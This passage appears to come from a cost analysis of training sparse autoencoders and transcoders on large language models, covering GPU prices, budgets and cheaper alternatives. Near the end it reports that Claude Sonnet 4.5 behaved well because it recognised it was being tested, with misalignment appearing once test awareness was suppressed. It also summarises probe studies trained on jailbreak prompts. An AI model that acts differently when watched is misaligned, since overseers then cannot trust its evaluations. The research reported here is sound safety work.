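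Google DeepMind trained over 1 trillion parameters for Gemma Scope 2, but its announcement gives no figure for compute. If each dictionary saw 4 to 16 billion tokens, as in the first release, dense training would have taken between $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ and $9.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs.

That is about the same as for the first Gemma Scope, which is odd because Gemma Scope 2 stored five times as much data. The way Google counts parameters may explain it. Lieberum and colleagues gave the first release "hundreds of billions" of parameters, which fits a count of one SAE per combination (about 220 billion), whereas all 2,000 SAEs together had about a trillion. If Google's figure of a trillion for Gemma Scope 2 also leaves out the extra sparsity levels, its compute was several times higher than this estimate.

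### What an H100-hour costs in late 2026

The estimates below use an H100 rental price of $2.95 per hour, which was the implied price on 28 November 2026 according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). This is 18% more than the $2.50 assumed for earlier stages. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

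Newer chips don't lower the bill at these prices. Nvidia's B200 cost $9.52 per hour, 3.2 times as much as an H100, for about 2.3 times the peak arithmetic speed and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. An H200 cost $6.88 per hour. It has more memory than an H100 but the same arithmetic speed.

H100 prices have also stopped falling. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that they fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then barely changed through March 2026. Prices for one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). A team that waits a year can expect cheaper labelling, but training will get cheaper only if the methods improve.

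Even a team with enough money may not be able to rent enough GPUs. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found it hard to rent even 64 H100s or H200s, less than a tenth of what a frontier-size CLT needs, and half the providers it asked had sold out completely.

### A cross-layer transcoder for DeepSeek-V3

Companies don't publish the dimensions of their closed frontier models, so an outsider has to base an estimate on an open one. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a mixture-of-experts model. All but the first few of its MLP blocks consist of smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to 8 of 256. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) gives the model's size as 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token.

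The model has 61 layers and an activation size of 7,168. The cost of a dictionary depends on these two dimensions, not on the parameter count. The newer, trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking has the same dimensions, so the model's age makes little difference to the cost.

Suppose the CLT has 30 million latents and trains on 16 billion tokens, like Anthropic's largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku. By the usual formulas it has 6.9 trillion parameters, ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3, and training takes

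$$(30 \times 10^{6}) \times 7{,}168 \times (16 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 61 + 7) \approx 6.5 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOPs}$$

The cost depends enormously on how efficiently the chips run.

| Assumption | H100-hours | Cost at $2.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse kernels, counting only the encoder's forward pass, 50% utilisation | 3,900 | $11,000 |
| Dense arithmetic, 50% utilisation | 367,000 | $1.1 million |
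| Sparse kernels, with the same overhead as the CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.8 million | $5.3 million |
| Dense arithmetic, 7% utilisation, as derived from *CLT-Forge* | 2.6 million | $7.7 million |

A budget of $11,000 would be too low, because it leaves out the overheads that slowed the Qwen run and the optimiser's memory traffic, which becomes a problem at this size. Adam normally updates every parameter at every step, whether or not its latent was active. With 16-bit weights and 32-bit averages, it moves about 22 bytes per parameter, or 150 TB per step for 6.9 trillion parameters. With batches of 8,192 tokens, the updates alone would take about 25,000 H100-hours, six times as long as the encoder's arithmetic. Batches of 131,072 tokens would cut this to 1,500 H100-hours.

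The $5.3 million estimate is probably too high, because the Qwen run may have used slower chips and gave each chip little work per step. With the larger CLT on 1,024 chips, each chip would handle nine times as many parameters. A strong engineering team could plausibly get below $1 million with sparse kernels, but it should time its code before budgeting for that.

The CLT also needs at least 860 H100s just to hold its weights and optimiser averages. On 1,024 chips, the dense run would take 15 days at 50% utilisation and three and a half months at 7%.

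#### Activations are a minor cost if nobody stores them

Saving the inputs and outputs of all 61 MLP blocks for 16 billion tokens takes 28 PB. At an assumed cloud storage price of $20 per terabyte per month, that costs $560,000 a month.

Generating the activations is far cheaper. Goodfire ran Kimi K2 Thinking at 14,000 tokens per second on each eight-chip machine. At that rate, 16 billion tokens take about 2,500 chip-hours, or $7,500 at the H100 price. The dense run on 1,024 chips would use about 12,400 tokens per second, so a single machine running the subject model could supply all 1,024 chips.

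Streaming through a buffer may be slower in practice, because the network has to carry all the data to the training chips. Goodfire saved one layer, which comes to 0.2 GB per second from each machine, but collecting both vectors from every layer would produce 24 GB per second per machine. Even if this halved the speed, streaming would cost a few percent as much as a month's storage.

#### Compared with training DeepSeek-V3

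DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs for the active parameters. The CLT would take 20% as much compute. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At $2.95 an hour, those hours would cost $8.2 million. At 50% utilisation, the CLT would take 13% as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3, rising to 94% at 7% utilisation.

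Training the CLT at five sparsity levels, as Lieberum and colleagues did with their SAEs, would multiply the compute by five. A model with 100 layers and twice the activation size would need about 3.2 times the compute for the same number of latents.

Thirty million latents may also be too few. A dictionary normally has many more latents than the block it replaces has neurons, but this one would have about 492,000 latents per layer, while each mixture-of-experts block in DeepSeek-V3 has about 526,000 neurons. The comparison is rough because only about 18,000 of those neurons are active on a token. Nobody seems to have shown how well a CLT works on a mixture-of-experts model of this size.

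### Dictionaries for one layer

A small grant could pay for a million-latent SAE on one layer. Training it on 3 billion tokens, the number Goodfire used for Kimi K2 Thinking, would take about 150 H100-hours, or $450. Running Kimi took Goodfire 480 chip-hours, which comes to $1,400 at the H100 price or $3,300 at the H200 price. Goodfire doesn't say which chip it used. Running the subject model therefore costs more than training the SAE, whereas for the CLT it is less than 1% of the total cost.

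The next table compares this SAE with larger dictionaries for a model of the same dimensions. The figures cover only training, with dense arithmetic at 50% utilisation.

| Dictionary | Latents | Tokens | Parameters | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, one layer | 1 million | 3 billion | 15 billion | 150 | $450 |
| SAE, one layer | 34 million | 16 billion | 480 billion | 26,000 | $76,000 |
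| PLTs, all layers | 30 million | 16 billion | 430 billion | 23,000 | $68,000 |
| CLT, all layers | 30 million | 16 billion | 6.9 trillion | 367,000 | $1.1 million |

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) look like a much better choice for a first attempt at tracing circuits in a model this large. Their graphs would be longer, but they take a sixteenth of the compute, and each layer's PLT fits on two H100s.

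The known public dictionaries on models above 100 billion parameters are all of the cheap kind. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3. One is for general reasoning and the other for mathematics, according to the model card, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*. Goodfire calls them the first for R1, but *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025), dated two months earlier, reports training SAEs on R1's activations. None of these sources gives a cost.

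The R1 SAEs seem useful. Goodfire found latents for behaviours such as backtracking, and could make R1 answer sooner by strengthening one labelled "answer quickly". But a finished dictionary is of little use to someone who can't run the model. At 8 bits per parameter, R1's weights take 671 GB, slightly more than the memory of eight H100s. Goodfire therefore also published databases of the text that most strongly activates each latent, which anyone can search on an ordinary computer.

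Open releases of dictionaries that cover every layer exist only for much smaller models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for all layers of seven Qwen models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. Anthropic's CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku might be among the larger examples, but the company has not disclosed that model's size.

### Does the relative cost rise with model size?

This is an open question, and the answer depends mostly on how many latents a larger model needs. For a model without experts, the parameter count is roughly $12Ld^2$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ the activation size. If its developer trained it on $D$ tokens, then the compute for a CLT with $N$ latents and $T$ training tokens, as a share of the compute for the model, is about

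$$\frac{3NdTL}{6 \times 12Ld^2 \times D} = \frac{NT}{24\,d\,D}$$

Adding layers to a model increases the compute needed per CLT latent, but it increases the model's own training compute just as fast, so depth doesn't change the ratio between them. With a fixed dictionary budget, that ratio falls as models get wider and train on more text. Anthropic's suggested CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which grow with the model, would take 1.3% and 1.6% of the compute used to train those models.

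Suppose that developers train larger models on proportionally more text and increase depth and width at the same rate, and that the CLT's training tokens grow in proportion to its latents, as the rule for rare concepts suggests. The CLT's training compute then stays a constant fraction of the model's if the number of latents grows as the model's parameter count to the power 2/3. For example, a CLT for a model with 1,000 times as many parameters could have 100 times as many latents without increasing that fraction.

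No one knows whether 100 times is enough. Gao and colleagues found that larger subject models needed more latents to reach the same error, but their results don't give an exponent for the number of concepts. The compute needed to find every concept already looks prohibitive. A CLT with just 67 million latents, trained on 36 billion tokens, would take as much compute as training DeepSeek-V3 itself. Templeton and colleagues called the compute needed for a complete dictionary untenable and proposed two solutions, splitting SAEs into experts and using gradient information to learn rare features from less data. The first has since been tried with Switch SAEs, but only on small models.

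Mixture-of-experts models take little compute to train for their size, which makes a CLT's compute large by comparison. A model with 671 billion parameters all active on every token would have taken $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs to train on the same text as DeepSeek-V3. The CLT would need the same compute as before, but that would be 1.1% of its subject model's training compute instead of 20%.

The same effect can make a large model seem to need little compute. In *Qwen-Scope*, the 35-billion-parameter model has an activation size of 2,048, the same as the 1.7-billion-parameter one, so training an SAE of a given width on a given number of tokens takes the same compute for either. However, *Qwen-Scope* also includes SAEs four times as wide for its two mixture-of-experts models, to capture finer distinctions. If experts allow a model to represent more concepts, its dictionary will need more latents.

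### The people who build it

Staff can easily cost more than chips. The paper by Templeton and colleagues has 26 authors. It appeared eight months after the group's work on a one-layer model, and scaling SAEs was a major priority for the group during that time. Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing project had 27 authors. Eight people built Gemma Scope, with two advisers, and nine are credited with the SAEs for R1.

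Author counts are a crude measure of effort. They give a week's work the same weight as a year's and omit support staff. Anthropic's circuit-tracing team listed separate contributions to methods, infrastructure, the graph interface and the case studies, and thanked the groups that ran the cluster and trained the models it studied.

If Gemma Scope's eight builders each spent six months on it, which is only a guess, they would have worked about 8,000 hours. At $60 an hour, which is far less than AI companies pay, their labor would cost $480,000, nearly five times as much as renting the chips.

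Strad's summary of a discussion among Anthropic's researchers gives some idea of where the effort goes. The mathematics of an SAE stays simple as the subject model grows, but the engineering gets harder once the SAE no longer fits on one GPU and someone has to decide how to split its parameters. The researchers also had to judge which code to write quickly for one experiment and which to engineer properly for continued use. Their engineers and scientists worked as one group and valued people who could do a range of both engineering and scientific work.

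#### Coding agents

AI coding agents have probably reduced this work a lot by late 2026, though it is hard to say by how much. Interpretability teams have used them for some time, and Goodfire published lessons from its own experience in *You and Your Research Agent* in October 2025. SemiAnalysis forecast in spring 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Code alone would write over 20% of all daily code commits by the end of the year.

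Much of the engineering in dictionary training suits agents because a program can check the result. For example, a sparse kernel has to give the same answer as dense multiplication, only faster, and activations collected from a modified inference server have to match those from an ordinary forward pass. An agent can keep working until the test passes and the code runs faster, so a group without a kernel specialist might now get a decent kernel.

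Other parts are harder to speed up. It may take days of training on a thousand chips to discover that a penalty weight is bad, and someone still has to decide whether the latents are any good. If engineering takes half of the staff time and agents make it four times as fast, total staff time falls by 37.5%, and it could fall by no more than half however fast the agents were.

SemiAnalysis names the growing use of agents as the most visible cause of the demand that pushed up GPU rental prices in early 2026. The rise in one-year contract prices between October 2025 and March 2026 added about $240,000 to the cost of a run of 367,000 H100-hours.

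### Adding it up

The last table combines the costs of the stages for the CLT on DeepSeek-V3, assuming the first full-size run succeeds. The low staff cost is based on ten people working for six months at $60 an hour, and the high one on ten people working for a year at $200 an hour.

| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Running the subject model | $7,500 | $17,000 |
| Storing activations | Almost nothing, with streaming | $560,000 for one month |
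| Training the CLT | $1.1 million | $7.7 million |
| Describing and scoring 30 million latents | $70,000 | $1.4 million |
| Staff | $600,000 | $4 million |
| Total | $1.8 million | $13.7 million |

Training is the largest item in both columns, and most of the difference between them comes from utilisation. Raising utilisation from 7% to 50% would save $6.6 million, more than the high estimate for the entire staff. A few good engineers would therefore save many times their cost on a dictionary this large. For the million-latent SAE on one layer, making the training code seven times as fast would save less than $3,000, so it would be better to accept slow code.

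## What fits a university budget

A typical academic researcher can use about four GPUs for a few days at a time. That is enough to train a wide SAE on a small model, and probably just enough for a CLT on a model with a billion parameters. A CLT for a model with eight billion parameters needs at least three times as many chips, so most groups that want one will have to use a CLT that a company has already trained.

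### What academic groups have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Those with more resources could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The most common GPUs were Nvidia's RTX 3090, A6000 and A100. Only 10% of respondents had access to H100s, then the newest, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

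The researchers recruited a small sample by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, and more groups probably have H100s by now. But Allen and Taufer still relied on the survey's figures in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026). Results were similar a year before the survey. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), which included people in industry, found that 62% of respondents had fewer than eight GPUs, while the 7% with more than a hundred had 86% of all the GPUs counted.

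Four A100s running for a week provide 672 A100-hours. An H100 has about 3.2 times the peak arithmetic speed of an A100, so this equals roughly 210 H100-hours.

Lack of memory can rule out a project even when a group has time for it. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 41% of respondents said their cluster couldn't run one job across several machines. Any dictionary they train has to fit on a single machine, and a machine with eight A100s has at most 640 GB of GPU memory. The CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base needs 942 GB for its weights and optimiser averages, so these groups couldn't train it in that form. Four RTX 3090s have 96 GB in total, less than half of what the CLT for Llama 3.2 1B needs.

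Research groups also have to share GPUs. According to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a campus cluster typically has a few hundred data-centre GPUs, which researchers use through an allowance of credits or hours, often after long delays. One survey respondent reported waiting two to three days for a GPU, and another said waits got much longer before conference deadlines.

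Public programmes can provide more. In the US, the ACCESS programme gives researchers time on national machines, approving small first projects quickly and reviewing large ones competitively. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. However, Allen and Taufer report that the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on national resources from 2014 to 2023. The award that funds ACCESS ends in 2027, and the permanent version of NAIRR is still being developed, so a group planning a project of several years can't count on either continuing in its present form.

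Access to compute also depends heavily on the country. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, all Swiss universities would soon share 10,000 H100s under the SwissAI initiative. Training the Qwen3-8B-Base CLT would take about half an hour on that many chips.

Buying a machine can be cheaper than renting if a group keeps it busy. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, a machine with eight A100s costs under $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon for five years costs about $650,000. Used continuously for five years, the purchased machine costs $0.57 per A100-hour, before electricity and staff. Renting an H100 at the November 2026 price of $2.95 per hour provides as much computation as an A100-hour for about $0.92. The purchased machine would therefore have to be in use at least 60% of the time to be cheaper.

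### What projects of different sizes take

The next table sorts projects by compute. Costs are based on $2.95 per H100-hour, and the last column assumes that four A100s would reach the same utilisation as the original chips.

| Project | H100-hours | Cost | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six SAEs with 16,384 latents, Gemma 2 2B (calculated) | 0.7 | $2 | Half an hour |
| One wide SAE, Qwen models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters | 36 to 110 | $110 to $325 | 1 to 4 days |
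| CLT for Llama 3.2 1B | 140 | $410 | 5 days |
| Chanin's study of SAE benchmarks | 580 to 730 | $1,700 to $2,200 | About 3 weeks |
| A full paper on transcoders | 1,000 to 1,200 | $3,000 to $3,500 | About 5 weeks |
| CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base | Up to 4,900 | Up to $14,500 | Does not fit |
| The search behind KronSAE's design | 7,900 | $23,000 | About 9 months |
| CLT for DeepSeek-V3 (estimated) | 367,000 to 2.6 million | $1.1 million to $7.7 million | Does not fit |

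The smallest project, training six SAEs at different sparsity levels on the same 200 million tokens, costs a dollar or two, including the activations. Runs of this size can show whether a new training rule works at all, and a student could try a hundred ideas for about $200. They are less useful for choosing between two good designs, because the random seed can change the ranking.

#### One wide SAE

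In *Teach the Way It Thinks*, Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University trained two wide SAEs and used the latents to decide which maths problems to train a language model on, and in what order. The SAE for Qwen3-1.7B had 131,072 latents and took 29 hours on four A100s (116 A100-hours). The one for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had about 98,000 latents and took 44 hours on eight A100s (352 A100-hours).

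Both SAEs used the same 80 GB of text. By the usual formulas, the one for the maths model should have needed slightly less compute, but it took three times as many GPU-hours. Jing and colleagues don't explain why. Even for an experienced group, one run can apparently take three times as many GPU-hours as a similar one, so a sensible budget for one SAE allows for that difference.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured a similar problem when training language models on academic hardware. With default settings, training took six times as long as they had calculated from FLOPs and peak speed. Searching for better settings, such as how to divide memory between chips, made training 4.3 times as fast on average. The search may be worthwhile for a run that takes weeks, but probably not for one that takes an afternoon.

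#### A cross-layer transcoder for a small model

For *CLT-Forge*, researchers mainly from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the University of Toronto trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B on a single machine with eight H100s. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 for their CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, so a university can train a CLT that works reasonably well on a model of this size.

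Four A100s, with 320 GB in total, would also have enough memory. The weights and optimiser averages take 204 GB and the gradients about 41 GB. The remaining 75 GB or so would have to hold the batch and everything else, so the team would probably need small batches.

#### A whole paper

Most papers need many dictionaries. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a total of 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours for its published experiments. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the table counts these as H100-hours. Renting H200s at the late-November price of $6.88 an hour would cost $6,900 to $8,300.

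Training used roughly three-quarters of the itemised compute. One transcoder for one layer typically took about three hours to train, and repeated runs on a single layer of Gemma 3 4B used about 300 H200-hours. Tuning and comparing JumpReLU transcoders used another 225 to 350 H200-hours. Training five sets of transcoders for all 34 layers of the model used only about 140 H200-hours, or 28 per set. Caching activations for one group of classification tests used 75 H200-hours, and building attribution graphs used 65.

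A set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for a four-billion-parameter model costs about $80 to train at the H100 price. The transcoders behind this figure were probably narrower than the widest ones in the paper, since each layer took less than an hour. Still, this is by far the cheapest reported way for a group to trace circuits with its own transcoders, and the group can train them one layer at a time on one chip.

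The project's funding was not typical for a university, because the Anthropic Fellows Program supported it and a company provided the compute. The total also leaves out exploratory runs that produced no published numbers. A group planning similar work should probably ask for twice as much, though that factor is a guess.

### Using dictionaries that others have trained

Using a published dictionary eliminates the training cost. For example, training a set of transcoders with 262,144 latents in every layer of Gemma 3 27B on 4 to 16 billion tokens would take 2,400 to 9,400 H100-hours at 50% utilisation, or $7,000 to $28,000. Anyone can download such a set for free, but the user still needs a chip with enough memory to hold the 27-billion-parameter model.

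| Release | Subject models | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | SAEs and PLTs with about 32,000 or 131,000 latents per layer |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | SAEs and PLTs for every layer; CLTs for the two smallest models |
| Qwen3 transcoders | Qwen3, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters | PLTs with about 164,000 latents per layer |
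| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen models, up to 35 billion parameters | SAEs for every layer |
| ByteDance's CLT | Qwen3-8B-Base | One CLT with 32,768 latents per layer |

Using published SAEs can save most of the compute needed to prepare a project. When Jing and colleagues began, nobody had published SAEs for Qwen models, so they spent 468 A100-hours training their own. Using those SAEs to select the training problems took 33 hours on A800s, which are A100s with slower links between chips. *Qwen-Scope* has since provided SAEs for Qwen models, and Jing and colleagues suggest that later projects use them.

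#### Missing layers and widths

Google DeepMind trained the full range of single-layer dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, from about 16,000 to a million latents, at only four depths (25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model). The sets that cover every layer offer fewer widths and sparsity levels. A researcher can use the released dictionaries to study how a concept splits as dictionaries widen at any of the four depths, but would have to train new ones to follow the same effect from layer to layer.

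For work other than circuit tracing, Google DeepMind recommends starting at one of the four depths, with about 64,000 or 256,000 latents and 30 to 60 of them active. The choice is harder for circuit tracing, because the release has no cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the larger Gemma 3 models.

#### Fine-tuned models

Many groups study a model they have trained further themselves, which has no released dictionary. A dictionary for the original model often still works. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the base version of Dream-7B and used them on a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. At five of the six layers tested, these SAEs did about as well as SAEs trained on the fine-tuned model. At layer 27, next to the output, they disrupted the model's predictions much more.

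That result covers one model and one kind of fine-tuning, and heavier training might change earlier layers too. But testing each new model takes little enough compute to do every time. A group can insert the published dictionary into its own model, measure the reconstruction error and the loss on a few million tokens, and train a new dictionary only for the layers where these are too high. Google DeepMind fine-tuned its base-model SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3, and a university could do the same for its own model instead of training new SAEs from random values.

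#### New architectures

Dream-7B had no published SAEs because it is a diffusion language model. It starts with masked text and fills in many positions at once, over repeated steps, instead of generating text from left to right. SAEs for it can therefore be trained on either the masked positions or the visible ones, and Wang and colleagues trained separate SAEs for each.

One study typically trained 36 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) per model, covering six layers at six sparsity levels, each with 16,000 latents and 150 million training tokens. By the usual formulas, training 36 such SAEs for Dream-7B takes between 4 and 28 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, depending on whether they all share one pass through the model. This compute costs less than $100, so a university studying a new architecture has good reason to train its own dictionaries.

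*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* recommends against transcoders with an expansion factor below four. It concludes that this practically rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models, whose blocks contain far more neurons. *Qwen-Scope* can still cover these models because its SAEs work on the residual stream and don't have to replace those blocks.

#### Faults in the dictionaries themselves

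A dictionary for the right model and layer can also have a misleading reconstruction score. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of many language models, a few enormous activation values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score, even if it reconstructs everything else badly. One of their SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

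They then tested published dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, the FVU outside the dominant direction was typically 2.1 times the overall FVU. In Qwen-Scope, the ratio was about 99, but it fell to roughly 1 once they removed the most extreme 0.8% of activations. Alibaba's team had also removed extreme activations during training but did not publish the cutoff. Anyone who uses these SAEs without a similar filter will get a misleading reconstruction score.

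Published dictionaries can have wasted latents too. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that only 63% of the latents in one Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for the 12-billion-parameter model activated on the sampled text. Some of the others may just represent rare concepts.

### Tools that run on someone else's chips

A group without a suitable GPU can build attribution graphs for free on Neuronpedia, but only for the models and dictionaries the site supports. Lindsey and colleagues also admit that the mechanisms people have found in small open models are often less exciting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

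Researchers can use small models to study substantive questions about language. Lindsey and colleagues describe work by Hanna and Mueller on ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". If the next words are "he was arrested", the file is what the suspect changed. If they are "was discarded", the file is the subject of a new clause. Llama 3.2 1B has latents that track where a clause ends, and changing them altered how the model continued the sentence. A linguistics department could do a similar study with published transcoders and no training budget.

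Shared inference services help with models that are too large for a university to run. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which the US National Science Foundation funds, hosts large open models and lets researchers read or change their activations over the internet. This suits experiments with a dictionary that is already trained. For a model with an activation size of 7,168, one layer's activations for a million tokens take 14 GB at 16 bits, which is easy to download. Training an SAE on 3 billion tokens would mean moving 43 TB, so the training would have to run where the model is hosted.

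### Whether universities should train their own

One view is that universities should leave dictionary training to companies and spend their time using and testing the results. When a dictionary is shared, later groups don't have to pay to train their own. Sharing also makes findings comparable, because two groups that study "Texas" latents in the same dictionary can check whether they mean the same latent. Academics can find faults, such as the hidden reconstruction error in Gemma Scope 2, without training anything at that scale.

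But relying on releases lets companies decide which models academics can study in detail, and with which training methods. A published dictionary also normally comes from one training run per setting, so its users can't tell which latents would reappear in another run. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that only about 22,000 of a transcoder's million latents had a close match in a second run.

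Delisle and Tan, at the University of Chicago, show how much a small group can do by training its own SAEs. They used rented H100s and free Amazon credits to train standard SAEs on ten models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 70B, usually five per model with different seeds. On GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Adding a small penalty on the size of the activations raised the matched share of the top 50 from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction or sparsity.

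The SAEs took little compute to train because they were narrow, with four times as many latents as activation dimensions, and used only 5 million distinct activations. For one SAE on the middle layer of the 70-billion-parameter model, the formulas give less than half an hour on an H100 at 40% utilisation, including the time to generate the activations. The actual training used 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower. Memory was the larger obstacle, and the researchers used two H200s to hold the model.

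Their results also help people who use published dictionaries. Leaving out the 1% to 4% of live latents that point partly along the dominant direction raised the matched share of the top 50 to between 78% and 96%, without retraining. Nobody could have established this from a single published dictionary, because measuring it takes several runs.

A group that wants to know how Gemma 3 answers a question about Texas should start with the released dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, since one trained on a small budget would probably be worse. A group has to train its own dictionaries to find out whether the latents are stable or whether a different training rule gives better ones, but narrow SAEs on one layer are often enough. Questions about CLTs on larger models are the hardest to afford. Comparing two designs with three seeds each on Qwen3-8B-Base would cost about $87,000 in GPU time, which few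 academic grants for interpretability could cover.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) proposes national computing infrastructure for academics, combined with open science, with priority for research on interpretability, safety and security. If a public programme trained a few large CLTs with several seeds and published them all, other groups could study their stability without each paying for six training runs.

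### What has become cheaper since 2024

Nobody seems to have measured how far costs have fallen overall. A single figure would be misleading because hardware, code and free releases help different people.

The price of renting an H100 for an hour has fallen by a factor of about 2.2 since late 2023, with all of the drop coming before mid-2025. This helps groups that rent GPUs, but it doesn't directly help groups that rely on a campus cluster, since they get an allowance of hours instead of paying the market price.

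Better code and training methods help anyone who trains a dictionary. For the Qwen3-8B-Base CLT, better sharding and sparse decoding made each training step 2.9 times as fast on the same GPUs. The share of dead latents has also fallen, from 65% in Anthropic's largest SAE of May 2024 to about 3% in ByteDance's CLT. At the same width and compute, this drop gives 2.8 times as many working latents. OpenAI had already reached 7% by June 2024, so most of this improvement is old. These factors come from different projects, so multiplying them would not give the saving for any real project.

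Compressing activations saves disk space. *CLT-Forge* reports a reduction for its Llama run that would save $320 a month at a storage price of $20 per terabyte per month, compared with the $410 that the training itself would cost.

Free releases of trained dictionaries have made by far the largest difference to what a university can afford. At the start of 2024, a group that wanted dictionaries for every layer of a model with several billion parameters had to train them itself. It can now download them for Llama 3.1 8B and for several sizes of Gemma and Qwen. For models outside these families, a group still has to pay the full price of training, except for what it saves by copying the released code and settings.

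Labelling with the cheapest suitable model of 2026 costs about a third as much as it did with the cheapest one of 2024. People still need an hour or two to read a graph properly, though language models can now do some of the grouping. CLTs take as much memory as before, unless a research group accepts lower precision or a different design.

Research money has become harder to get in the US. Allen and Taufer report that the National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants in fiscal year 2025, and that the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. A proposal also takes staff time to write, whether or not it is funded. At $60 an hour, seven hours of that work costs $420, as much as the chips for the Llama 3.2 1B CLT.

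## Whether cheaper methods answer the same questions

If someone can name a concept in advance, a linear probe can detect it for a few cents and usually works better than an SAE. Dictionaries are more useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, though raw neurons and tools that turn activations into text are now competitive alternatives. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which have trained some of the largest dictionaries, have since moved their interpretability research towards other methods.

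### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds the results. A team trains it on activations from labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They usually find it by averaging the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other.

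In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAEs with probes at detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Their training set had 4,046 prompts. If the average prompt had 500 tokens, which is a guess, running them through the first 20 layers takes about half a minute on an H100 at 50% utilisation and costs about 3 cents. Fitting the probe's 3,584 weights adds almost nothing to that. Making a steering vector from 200 such prompts would take under two seconds. Training an SAE with 131,072 latents at the same layer on 8 billion tokens takes about 61 H100-hours and costs about $180, more than 6,000 times the cost of the probe.

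Smith and colleagues chose a task where they thought SAEs might have an advantage. A probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data, so it should work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained on four jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals) and tested on two others. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful text in capitals.

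The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training examples. About 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, and fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's whole reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had probably lost some of the relevant information.

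The SAE did help clean the data. Its latents showed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the team removed these differences before the final comparison. The probe might otherwise have learned the formatting, so part of its good result is due to the SAE.

Other methods can find such flaws too. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 datasets and found no overall advantage for SAEs. SAEs at first looked better at finding spurious correlations and badly labelled data, but simple baselines did about as well. According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, SAE results repeatedly looked promising until the researchers worked hard on the alternative.

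There is less evidence on steering, though Smith and colleagues cite a negative result for SAEs from another group. Simple steering vectors have at least proved useful in practice. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. The vector only partly removed the awareness, so the true rate could be higher.

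### Why Google DeepMind changed course

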